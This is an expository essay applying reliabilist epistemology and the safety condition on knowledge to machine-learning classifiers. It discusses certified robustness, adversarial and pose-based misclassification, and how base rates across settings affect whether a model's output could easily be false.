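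Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that Beebe's method always ends in a description so narrow that the method it describes is either 100% or 0% reliable. Buijsman's example is someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them. For whole numbers from 1 up, this works only for 2 × 2. It gives the right answer one time in 100 if both numbers are between 1 and 10, one time in four if both are 1 or 2, and every time if both must be 2. Because each restriction changes the success rate, Beebe has to keep narrowing the description until only 2 × 2 is left. Someone who adds 2 and 2 to find 2 × 2 would then be using a perfectly reliable method. In the same way, a classifier that always gives the same photograph the same label is either 100% or 0% reliable on that photograph. Asking whether the method is reliable is then the same as asking whether the label is right, which is what the user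 wanted to find out.

Buijsman doubts there is a principled way to keep some statistical factors and drop the rest. In practice, an evaluator could use only factors that people can observe without knowing the answer, such as darkness or background, and only groups large enough to measure. They should also choose these factors before seeing the results. Different evaluators might still choose different factors, so this doesn't give Conee and Feldman the general rule they ask for.

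### Measuring reliability over a smaller range

Buijsman keeps the broad description of the method but measures its reliability over a limited range of cases. He imagines a user who can't see a photograph and knows only that an AI system has found a dog in it. The system was right more than 90% of the time on a test set, but that set was a small part of its possible inputs.

He argues that nearly every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most systems have no label for nonsense, so they will identify objects in pure static. Tiny changes to a picture of a yellow bus can make a network label it an ostrich. Unusual but realistic pictures cause errors too. When Alcorn and colleagues tested an image model in 2019 on vehicles in all sorts of positions, it mislabeled 97% of the poses. It labeled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplow.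 Models can also become unreliable when the world changes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, sudden purchases of garden equipment stopped being a good sign of credit card fraud.

Yet people sometimes seem justified in believing what such a system outputs. Some models predict house prices better than people do, as long as the houses resemble those in the training data. If beliefs based on these predictions are justified, and justification requires reliability, we can't be measuring reliability over all possible inputs. Buijsman concludes that we have to measure it over a smaller range. He thinks he has ruled out the alternative, a narrower description of the method, because three of the four rules give broad descriptions and Beebe's collapses.

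The examples with static and overturned buses are the weaker part of this argument, because few reliabilists need to count them equally with ordinary photographs. Conee and Feldman work with a definition from William Alston that considers only the sort of situations we typically encounter. Buijsman's better example is a system that guesses gender from faces and is much more accurate for some groups than for others. All the faces are typical, so Alston's definition would average over them and could count a belief about a white man's face as unreliable because of errors on other people's faces, even though Buijsman thinks such a belief can be justified.

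He restricts the range in two ways. First, the other inputs must be similar to the actual one and differ only in plausible ways, so a face may have a different nose but not a third eye. Computer scientists have ways of measuring how similar two inputs are. Second, the beliefs must have similar content, because a model can be good at recognizing hammers and bad at recognizing printers. If it has just labeled something a hammer, we should look at the cases in which it outputs "hammer" and those in which it should have.

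That second group includes hammers the model missed, and it isn't obvious that these should count. The background rule's "waterbird" labels are right 85% of the time. If we also count as errors the 56 waterbirds it missed because they had land behind them, the figure falls to about 81%. The missed birds should matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the rule, but 85% is more relevant to someone who already has the label "waterbird" and only needs to know how often that label is wrong.

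Calling this a smaller range or a narrower method makes no difference in a test, because "this model, measured on dim photographs" and "this model on dim photographs, measured on all of them" cover the same cases. Buijsman's proposal improves on Beebe's because it chooses cases by their similarity to the one at hand, regardless of whether the model got them right. Adding the two numbers to find 2 × 2 is then unreliable, because the range also includes 2 × 3, where adding gives the wrong answer. But he doesn't specify how similar the cases must be, and he admits that the range has to be reasonably large but not too large.

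### Reliable by luck

David Henderson and Terence Horgan oppose small ranges and use a variation on the fake barns to explain why. In their version, every yellow building in the area is a real barn, and every facade is some other color. Athena has years of experience with barns. She mistakes many of the facades for barns, so her method is unreliable in this area, though it works well elsewhere. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. She now believes that every yellow building is a barn, and she is always right as long as she stays in the area.

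Henderson and Horgan think that Athena is justified and Fortuna isn't, although a purely local measure of reliability gives the opposite result. They would measure reliability over a wide range of possible worlds. Peter Graham replies that this is too demanding, since some birds recognize their mates by beak color alone, which works where they live but not everywhere. He thinks Fortuna's problem is that her method works by luck. Buijsman agrees, and accepts reliability over a small range as long as it is not accidental.

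Athena's case is harder for him. If the area with the facades is large and varied enough to fill the whole range of similar cases, he accepts that her beliefs there are unjustified, though she may not be to blame for them. If the area is small, the range will include many ordinary barns, and her beliefs will still be justified.

Buijsman leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability to future work. Graham's theory concerns reliability in normal circumstances, meaning those in which a process acquired its function. For a trained model, these might be circumstances like those in the training data, but carelessly collected data can leave out normal cases. They might also be the uses the designers intended, but designers can expect too much or too little of a model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled tasks its designers hadn't expected. Buijsman therefore doesn't define the range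 of circumstances by what is normal, but he still thinks training can explain why a model's success is not accidental.

Shortcuts make this explanation doubtful. Fortuna's rule about yellow buildings is much like the classifier's rule about gulls and water, except that she learned hers from a single barn. The classifier learned its rule from thousands of photographs, and training kept the rule because it worked on them. If that is enough to make the rule's success non-accidental, then the same is true of a rule that recognizes waterbirds by the photographer's signature. A better test might be whether something keeps the feature and the answer together where people use the model. The water rule does better on this test than the signature rule, though it would still be unreliable at a pond with many warblers.

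### The same rule in different environments

Dusi's *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality* also proposes a more local measure, on which a method is rational in a given environment if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. Conditions are normal when nothing has tampered with the method's success. This excludes, for example, a guardian angel who adjusts a room's temperature to match a broken thermometer.

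His main example is take-the-best, a heuristic for comparing two things, such as the creditworthiness of two companies. The user has several yes-or-no cues, for instance whether a company has well-qualified employees. The cues are ranked by validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives when it distinguishes the two companies. The heuristic has three steps:

1. Look at the most valid cue that remains.
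2. If only one company has it, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1, and guess if no cues are left.
3. Choose the company that has the cue.

A more thorough method gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights for each company and chooses the higher total. Goldman listed the failure to consider all the relevant evidence among the unreliable processes, so take-the-best looks bad by his standard. But whether ignoring the other cues does any harm depends on the weights. Suppose company A has only the first of three cues and company B has only the other two:

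| | Total with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Company A (first cue only) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company B (second and third cues) | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Take-the-best chooses A in both columns. With the first set of weights, it never disagrees with the weighted sum, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together:

Wⱼ > Σ Wₖ, summing over all k > j

With the first set, the later cues can't outweigh an earlier one, so ignoring them doesn't change the choice. With the second set, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, and the weighted sum chooses B.

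Take-the-best can be reliable in both types of environment, although Dusi describes it as reliable in the first and unreliable in the second. Three yes-or-no cues allow 28 pairings of companies whose cues aren't identical, and take-the-best and the weighted sum disagree only on A against B. If the weighted sum is always right and every pairing is equally common, take-the-best is still right 27 times out of 28. It becomes unreliable only if companies like A and B are often paired. Similarly, the gull classifier's success at the pond depends on how often landbirds appear in front of water.

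Dusi also points out that a method can do better than the alternatives and still be too unreliable to trust. A method that is right 30% of the time beats one that is right 20% of the time, but nobody should believe either. Developers who report only that a new model outperforms an older one haven't shown that the new model is right often enough to be believed.

Judging a heuristic's reliability relative to an environment explains how it can deserve trust in one place and not in another, but we then have to decide how to describe the environment. The pond belongs to "places where people photograph birds", "ponds" and "ponds with reeds in the warbler season", and the classifier may have a different success rate in each. Lyons asks what we should say about a process that works beside some rocks but fails a few feet away. He treats describing the environment as a separate problem from describing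 the process and doesn't try to solve it.

### The whole network or the mechanism inside it

The network may have learned several rules, not just one as we have assumed so far. Suppose the classifier recognizes some gulls by their bills and others by the water behind them. When it labels a gull correctly because of its bill, we could count either the whole network or just the mechanism that responds to bills as the method.

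Lyons's definition could support either answer. The network runs the same sequence of calculations on every photograph, which suggests a single algorithm. But he also discusses evidence that people have two ways of reading a word aloud, looking up the whole word and converting its letters into sounds. Psychologists treat these as different processes in the same reader. Kelly Becker's rule, which Baker-Hytch describes, points more clearly to the mechanism. Becker chooses the narrowest process that helped cause the belief and can be described without mentioning what the belief is about.

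Whether the method is the whole network or a single mechanism within it affects which labels are safe. Suppose the bill mechanism correctly labels a photograph "gull" because the bird's bill is clearly visible. If the gull had flown off a second earlier, the photograph would have shown a warbler in the reeds, and the water mechanism would have produced a false "gull". If the method is the whole network, this nearby error makes the actual label unsafe, at least on the versions of safety that allow no errors. The error doesn't count if the method is the bill mechanism, because a different method produced it.

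For a user, it is better to treat the whole network as the method. Lizzie would have had to pick up her phone to get the wrong forecast, but the person at the pond would have pointed the camera, pressed a button and read the label in both cases, without knowing which mechanism produced it. If we excused every error from another mechanism, we would ignore errors that could easily have misled them.

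Knowing the mechanism still helps an evaluator find those errors. If experiments on the network's internals show that it relied on the water this time, the evaluator can test other birds with water behind them. If it relied on the bill, the evaluator can test birds with similar bills, and also check how much the photograph would have to change before the network relied on the water instead. If the photograph would have to be very different, the warbler isn't a nearby case, and the label may be safe even when the method is taken to be the whole network.

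### Answers that could not have been false

Mathematical answers create a further difficulty for safety. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses an example of Pritchard's in which Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random, but it happens to show 156, which is correct. Mathema doesn't know the answer, because he was lucky. But 12 × 13 could not have been anything other than 156, so Sosa's version counts his belief as safe, just as it did with the gull that could not have been another kind of bird. By the same reasoning, every correct arithmetic answer from a language model would be safe, however the model arrived at it.

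Pritchard solves the problem by counting any false belief that Mathema could easily have formed on the same basis, such as that 12 × 13 is 157. Williamson's version already covers such errors. Jaakko Hirvelä counts beliefs that belong to the same subject of inquiry, here "what is 12 times 13?", and come from the same intellectually virtuous method.

Repeating the question would expose the broken calculator, but not someone who adds instead of multiplying, because they will answer 4 to 2 × 2 every time. To find that fault, we have to ask a similar question, such as 2 × 3, to which they will answer 5. The same applies to a model that has memorized the answer to 12 × 13 or uses a rule that happens to work for those numbers. An evaluator should therefore repeat the question, in case the model's answers vary, and change the numbers.

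How far to vary the question again depends on how we describe the method. If a model multiplies two-digit numbers perfectly but fails with ten-digit numbers, its failures seem irrelevant to its answer for 12 × 13. Zhao discusses a similar case from Sven Bernecker, in which Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar about a game and correctly learns that it was a tie. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about exact scores, and this one could easily have told her the score instead. Mia seems to know that the game was a tie, so the possibility of an error about the score shouldn't count against her. A defender of safety can say that "who won?" and "what was the score?" are different questions, but then needs a rule for deciding which questions are similar enough.

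Zhao thinks no such rule will give the right result in every case. He compares Roger, whose friend tries to lie to him but is mistaken and so tells him the truth, with students whose teacher reliably teaches them about evolution without believing in it. The students seem to know what she taught them, while Roger was just lucky. Yet neither Roger nor the students could easily have been wrong about what they heard, only about whether the speaker believed it. If we count that error, both beliefs are unsafe, and if we don't, both are safe.

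This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use safety to explain the difference between Roger and the students. It matters less for testing a model's arithmetic, where the evaluator can state the range of questions in advance, such as all products of two-digit numbers. The result then applies to that range, and someone who asks about larger numbers needs a new test.

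## Defining nearby cases by small changes to the input

An evaluator can test a model's arithmetic on similar questions by changing the numbers in them. A color photograph also consists of numbers, three for each pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Computer scientists often treat two photographs as close if these numbers differ only a little. Buijsman had measures like this in mind for his range of similar inputs. Evaluators can also use them as a way to test whether an output "could easily have been false".

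Vandenburgh sets out the idea, though he doesn't think it works as it stands. The nearby cases are those within some distance ε (epsilon) of the actual one, and a label is unsafe if the network also returns it in a nearby case where it is false. Let f(x) be the network's label for photograph x, t(x) the true label and ‖x′ − x‖ the distance between two photographs. The label for x is unsafe if there is a photograph x′ such that

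‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x) and t(x′) ≠ f(x′)

This corresponds to Sosa's version of safety, because it only looks for cases in which the person would have formed the same belief.

Most research on small changes is about a different property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at x if its label stays the same at every point within distance ε, a region known as a ball:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

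The true label doesn't appear in this definition. A classifier that labeled every photograph "gull" would be perfectly robust, in the same way that a stopped clock always shows the same time. Four things can happen when we change a correctly labeled photograph slightly:

| | The truth stays the same | The truth changes |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays the same | The label is still correct | The same belief would now be false |
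| The label changes | The person would have a different, false belief | The new label may or may not be correct |

Local robustness rules out the bottom row. Sosa's version of safety rules out the top right cell, so a network can be robust without meeting that condition. The false beliefs in the bottom left cell don't make the original label unsafe on Sosa's version, but they may on Williamson's, which also covers similar beliefs.

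### When the truth changes and the label doesn't

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the picture still shows the same thing but the model's label changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite kind, where the picture shows something different but the label stays the same, using networks that recognize handwritten digits. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but networks that were too robust to such changes still labeled it 3.

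One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a mathematical proof of its robustness. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that the network would give the correct label and keep it even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a program that altered 100 digits within this limit to look more like other digits, then asked people to label the results. The network kept the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the people on only 63%, because many of the digits now looked like different ones. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, the network agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it only guaranteed that the label would stay the same, which is an error when the change turns the image into a different digit.

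Making a network more robust can make this problem worse. With the limit set at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people about half the time on altered digits that people now read differently, while the robust networks agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

These failures don't show up in ordinary tests, because the collection contains few digits halfway between a 3 and a 5. The collection also contains correlations that survive large changes to the input, so a network can be robust because it relies on a shortcut. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, though presumably not in handwriting generally.

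Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images for which anyone had managed to train strongly robust networks, so it is less clear how much the problem matters in practice for photographs. The problem also depends on the size of the ball. If ε is so small that the true label can't change within the ball, a network that is correct at x and robust around it is correct throughout the ball. But the evaluator has to establish separately that the true label stays constant, because a robustness test doesn't show this.

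### How randomized smoothing certifies a label

A certificate is a proof that a label stays constant within a stated distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, produce one by adding random noise to the photograph. They measure distance by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The method works as follows:

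1. Make many copies of the photograph and add noise to each. The noise is a random number for every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label, or no label if none is clearly ahead.
4. Estimate p_A, the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B, the share that get the runner-up. To be cautious, use a low estimate for p_A and a high one for p_B.
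5. Calculate the radius within which the most common label is certain to stay the same:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 99% of the noisy copies are labeled "gull" and 1% "warbler". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33,

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The formula works because altering the photograph slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most "gull" votes from such a move. With two possible labels, its share of "gull" votes after a change of size d is

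Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. In our example, a change of 0.5 reduces the share from 99% to 91% at worst. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and "gull" could lose its majority. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the method can be used with networks of any size. It also can't be improved without further information, because for any change larger than R there is some network with the same vote shares whose majority label would be different.

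The certificate applies to the majority label, which can differ from the label the network gives to the original photograph. It can also be wrong, because the vote shares are estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 100,000 to estimate its share, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

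More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of the test photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifier they used for the largest radius labeled only 44% of unaltered photographs correctly. These were leading results in 2019 but may not be the limits of certification today. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes negative results about smoothing and later versions of it that allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

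### What a certified radius leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. Cohen and colleagues used images of up to 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 color values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them shifts each value by about 0.3% of its range, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three color values from 0 to 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so even that can fall outside the certified ball.

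Replacing the water behind a bird with grass changes the image far more than the small changes a certificate covers. A certificate for the label "gull" therefore doesn't show whether the network would still return "gull" if the bird were in front of grass, or if a warbler were in front of the same water. If the network relies entirely on the water, and the noise leaves the water recognizable, nearly all the noisy copies will get the same label, so an incorrect "gull" label could have a large certified radius.

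A p_A of 99% means that the network gave the same label to 99% of the noisy copies, not that the label has a 99% chance of being correct. If the bird is a warbler, the network may be wrong about every copy.

### Small changes that change the label

Networks without such protection can be fragile. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) looked for photographs that a network would label differently if one pixel were changed. Their program started with 400 random combinations of a position and a color. In each round it mixed these to make 400 new combinations, each of which replaced an old one if it moved the network further toward a wrong label. The program ran for up to 100 rounds and needed only the probabilities that the network gave each label.

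On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the one-pixel attack worked on between 22.6% and 35.2% of the images, depending on the network. It worked on 68% of the images in another version of the collection that included already blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded images. Against AlexNet, a network from 2012, it worked on 16% of ImageNet photographs, even though one pixel is a much smaller part of those pictures. Researchers have since tried one-pixel attacks on medical images and on systems that recognize facial expressions, and they are still studying them (*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, 2026). A better understanding of how models work has helped both attackers and defenders, and by 2025 neither side had clearly won.

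An ordinary change in the scene can also change the label. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, the source of the overturned school bus in Buijsman's argument, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, on 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles. The network recognized the objects from familiar angles 83% of the time. When the researchers rotated each object at random and varied its position and distance from the camera, the network was right only 3% of the time for the typical object.

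The 97% figure comes from an experiment in which every orientation was equally likely, although buses are rarely upside down, and in some of the pictures the object was far away. It therefore isn't an error rate for buses on a road. The tests of small changes are more relevant here. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had recognized and changed one thing at a time. Rotating the object about 8 degrees in the most sensitive direction was typically enough to cause an error, as was moving it two pixels sideways or changing its apparent size by about 5%.

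Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, so checking with a similar network wouldn't have helped much. Additional training helped mainly with the objects used in that training. After AlexNet had trained on poses of the 30 objects that had caused errors, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it still misclassified 89.2% of random poses of different objects of the same kinds.

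AlexNet and Inception-v3 are old networks, and current models may not make the same mistakes at the same rates. An evaluator can run the same tests on the model in question, starting from the actual photograph.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide to what could easily have happened

Vandenburgh has two objections to defining nearby cases by pixel distance. The first is that a case that could easily have happened can be very far away by this measure. If a patient stands a few centimeters to one side during a chest X-ray, the whole image shifts, so pixels that showed bone may now show lung. An extreme example is a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes every pixel to the opposite color, although the pattern looks the same.

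Alcorn and colleagues' rotations are similar. Turning a bus by 8 degrees is a small change to the scene, but it can alter much of the picture. A network could have a certificate for every existing photograph of the bus and still fail when the bus turns slightly, because the new photograph lies outside the balls that the certificates cover.

In the second objection, the hospital has a genuine X-ray of a Covid patient. We then imagine that the patient is healthy and a hacker has replaced their X-ray in the hospital's records with an exact copy of the Covid image. The distance between the two images is zero, so every ball, however small, includes the case where a Covid diagnosis would be false. But much would have to be different for this to happen, and in an ordinary hospital it is not a nearby possibility.

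An identical image can also come from a case that really is nearby. The driver among the fake barns could easily have looked at a facade, which might produce exactly the same picture as a real barn. The pixel distance is zero for both the hacked record and the facade, so no measure that compares only the images can distinguish the two cases, which differ in how the images were produced.

The definition with t(x) has the same problem because it assumes that each image has one true label. That assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, where the correct label is whatever digit people read. It fails for a disease that doesn't always show on an X-ray, since a sick patient and a healthy one can have the same image.

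### Measuring closeness in other ways

Instead of comparing pixels, an evaluator can compare what the network makes of them. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, known as a representation, and two photographs of the same bird in slightly different positions may have similar representations even if their pixels differ. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, use this to check individual labels. They choose one or more layers and, in each, find the training examples within distance ε of the new input. The labels of these examples determine the result:

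| Labels of the nearby training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the label that the network returned | "I know" |
| The network's label and at least one other | "I may know" |
| None nearby in some layer, or only other labels | "I don't know" |

If ε is close to zero, there are no neighbors and every result is "I don't know". A very large ε makes the neighbors include examples of every kind, so every result is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the value that gives the most "I know" results on a separate set of examples.

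This could solve the problem of the shifted X-ray, provided that the network represents shifted images similarly. But a network that has learned a shortcut may represent photographs similarly because they share the feature the shortcut relies on. Suppose that a network trained on Waterbirds represented only the background. For a landbird over water, the neighbors would be other photographs with water, 85% of which show waterbirds. If ten of these were chosen at random as the neighborhood, all ten would show waterbirds about one time in five, and the result would be "I know" even though the label was wrong. If the training data had no landbirds over water, all ten would always show waterbirds.

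A measure that always placed pictures of the same kind of thing closer together than pictures of different things would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the original task, because we could then label any new picture correctly, without the classifier, by finding the closest labeled example.

Even if we had this measure, it would be the wrong one for safety. A gull on a cliff at night would be closer to the gull at the pond than a warbler in the same reeds would be. For safety, the warbler should count as close, because it could easily have been there instead of the gull.

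Evaluators can also choose changes by what they mean instead of measuring the distance between images. They can move the camera, dim the light or turn the bird, and check that the label stays the same. The size of a change is then measured in degrees and centimeters, as in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, and the shifted X-ray counts as close to the original. For a language model, the corresponding test is to reword a statement without changing its meaning.

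Changes that preserve meaning also preserve the correct label, so they test robustness. To look for cases where the same label would be false, the evaluator needs changes that alter the correct label and as little else as possible, such as replacing the gull with a warbler in front of the same water. Such changes are harder to automate. When the limit was 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, while the researcher working by hand did so in 88%.

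### Do adversarial examples matter when nobody is attacking?

Vandenburgh thinks that a model can be trustworthy even if an attacker could fool it. People are easy to fool too. Someone could paint mules to look like zebras, but this doesn't stop ordinary visitors to a zoo from knowing that they are looking at zebras. Safety depends on how likely an attack is where people use the model, and he accepts that it can be likely, for instance on social media. Alcorn and colleagues give this view some support by pointing out that the carefully chosen pixels of an attack have almost no chance of appearing by accident. But their own examples, such as overturned buses, can occur without an attacker.

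Rathkopf and Heinrichs are more worried in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023). A strange error is one that no normal person would make in good conditions. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a network labeled "gibbon" with 99% probability after someone altered the image imperceptibly. They also borrow a thought experiment from Humphreys about Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally looks at a cube and says it is a hippopotamus.

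Rathkopf and Heinrichs, like Humphreys, conclude that we have to consider what kind of errors Roger makes as well as how many. They imagine an oncologist who has been right about 950 patients out of 1,000 and an AI system that has been right about 990. The oncologist judges a new patient eligible for chemotherapy, and the system classifies her as ineligible. A reliabilist would conclude that the system's answer is better justified, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs don't think that follows.

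If both records apply to patients like this one, it is hard to see why strangeness should change the conclusion. If the two make mistakes independently, the system is right about 84% of the time when they disagree. A strange error might still do more harm than an ordinary one, which would affect what the hospital should do.

But strange errors make it harder to know whether the records apply. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that we know roughly what mistakes other people make because we make similar ones ourselves, so we can often guess which patients would be difficult for an oncologist. We can't do this for a network whose errors make no sense to us, so we have less reason to think that this patient isn't one of the 1%.

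Vandenburgh replies that strange errors aren't unique to machine learning. Mistaking papier-mâché for a barn would also seem strange to someone who thought about what the two are made of. He thinks the important question is how likely such errors are. Strangeness can even be an advantage when the user sees the input, since nobody looking at a cube would believe it was a hippopotamus. An ordinary mistake, such as "gull" for a warbler, is more dangerous for the person at the pond because they wouldn't notice it.

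Adversarial examples may also matter for what they reveal about a network's method. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner 2020) reviews research suggesting that networks detect features in these examples that help with prediction but that people can't understand. Buckner wants a theory of such artifacts, and HLRS's *The strangest error* notes that he doesn't always regard them as errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope that such a theory would make strange errors easier to predict.

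If Buckner is right, an altered photograph can be useful evidence even where nobody would alter one. Vandenburgh can still say the altered photograph is not a nearby case. But if the label depends on a pattern people can't see, a new camera or a different image format might change that pattern without anyone intending to fool the network. Whether this makes the label unsafe depends on how easily such a change could have happened at the pond.

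## Defining nearby cases by what the setting could easily have presented

A record of the birds that people photograph at the pond would be a better guide to how easily a warbler could have turned up there than the distance between two photographs. If one in three of the pond photographs that the classifier labels "gull" shows a warbler, the label could easily be wrong. If only one in ten thousand does, a mistake is possible but remote.

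This suggests a different definition of "easily false". Take all the cases that the setting could have presented and that lead to the same output, and count each kind as often as it occurs there. The output is easily false if the false share among these cases is above some threshold τ:

P(output is false | this output, this setting) > τ

Vandenburgh proposes something similar, using the example of a Covid detector that can tell Covid patients from healthy people but also returns "Covid" for patients with SARS, a related disease. Where SARS is rare, he thinks its diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. He thinks of the patient as a random draw from the people who come to that hospital.

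### One detector in two hospitals

Suppose the detector returns "Covid" for 95% of Covid patients, 90% of SARS patients and 0.1% of healthy people. Two hospitals each test 1,000 people:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covid patients | 100 | 100 |
| SARS patients | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy people | 899 | 800 |
| "Covid" results | 96.8 | 185.8 |
| False "Covid" results | 1.8 | 90.8 |
| False share of "Covid" results | 1.9% | 48.9% |
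| Overall accuracy | 99.3% | 90.4% |

The detector works the same way in both hospitals. With a threshold of 5%, a "Covid" result could not easily have been false in hospital A, but in hospital B it is nearly as likely to be wrong as right.

Hospital B's accuracy is 90.4% even though about half of its "Covid" results are false. Accuracy is an average over everyone tested, and most of them are healthy and easy to classify. If the hospital tested another 9,000 healthy people, its accuracy would rise to 99.0%, but the false share of its "Covid" results would also rise slightly, to 51.2%. Small changes in the mix of patients are also hard to notice from accuracy alone. With five SARS patients in hospital A instead of one, accuracy falls only from 99.3% to 99.0%, but the false share rises above 5%.

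The verdict can also differ between outputs. In hospital B, the detector's "no Covid" results are wrong only 0.6% of the time, so a doctor there could accept them and still check every positive result.

Vandenburgh instead applies his threshold to each possibility separately, counting it as nearby if its own probability, given the output, is high enough. This makes no difference in the two hospitals, since SARS patients receive about 1% of the "Covid" results in A and 48% in B. But suppose that twenty rare diseases each accounted for 1% of the "Covid" results. None of them would reach the 5% threshold, although one result in five would be false. The same would happen in hospital B if we divided its SARS patients into ten equal age groups and counted each as a separate possibility, since each group would account for only 4.8% of the results. Adding up all the false results avoids this problem.

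The definition has to use frequencies in the setting rather than the chance that this patient has Covid now, because the patient already has Covid or doesn't when the doctor reads the result. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *Knowledge and Objective Chance* that a true proposition about the present or the past has a chance of 1. If we considered only what could still happen, every true diagnosis would be safe, so we have to imagine drawing a patient from the setting again.

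### Vandenburgh's causal version

Frequencies alone don't show whether the detector got a particular answer for the right reason. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, adds this requirement with a small causal model. Two kinds of error can come between a disease and a test result: something else can trigger a positive result, or something can block one. For the Covid detector:

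positive = (Covid and not blocked) or triggered

A belief is causally safe if it is true in every relevant alternative in which the person has the same evidence. An alternative is relevant if each error in it meets at least one of two conditions:

1. Given the evidence, the error's probability is above a cutoff.
2. The error occurred in the actual case.

If a Covid patient's lungs led to a positive result, no error occurred, so only probable errors matter. With a 5% cutoff, the diagnosis is causally safe in hospital A and unsafe in hospital B, as before.

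The second condition matters when the detector is right by accident. If the space above the patient's shoulders, rather than the disease, triggered the result "Covid", the diagnosis is unsafe even if the patient has Covid and such errors are rare. By the same reasoning, a correct "gull" triggered by the water is unsafe even on the coast where every bird is a gull and the false share is zero. The condition is therefore stricter than a visitor to that coast needs.

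It also depends on who draws the causal model. Someone could argue that water belongs in the model as a normal sign of gulls, not as an error. Vandenburgh accepts that such choices are contentious. He discusses a broken thermometer that a hidden person always sets to the right temperature. The verdict changes depending on whether that person counts as an error or as part of how the thermometer works.

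The causal version does better with near misses. Vandenburgh considers a version of Comesaña's party in which the guest gives a false name, and the host would have moved the party if the guest had given his real one. The host didn't move it, and people rarely move parties after telling guests where to go. One near miss hardly changes how often that happens, so the guest's belief is causally safe. The same goes for the photographer who almost left the coast for the pond.

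### The smallest shift that causes too many errors

A developer may not know yet where people will use the model. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) therefore choose how much error would be too much and look for the smallest change in the data that would cause it. They argue that engineers can more easily say how much loss they would tolerate than guess how much conditions will change.

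To measure the size of a change, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the frequency of case x in the original data and Q(x) its frequency after the change, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

D is zero if nothing changes and grows as cases that were rare become common. A model's stability is the smallest value of D that brings its average loss up to the chosen limit. Higher stability means that it takes a bigger change to reach that limit.

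For a classifier that is simply right or wrong, the average loss is its error rate. Suppose that the error rate is p and the limit is q. If we allow any change at all, the smallest one multiplies the frequency of every case the model gets wrong by q/p, and of every case it gets right by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Singling out particular errors would make the change larger without raising the error rate any further. Wrong cases now make up a share q of the total and right ones 1 − q, so

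stability = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For an error rate of 1% and a limit of 10%, this gives

0.1 × ln(10) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144

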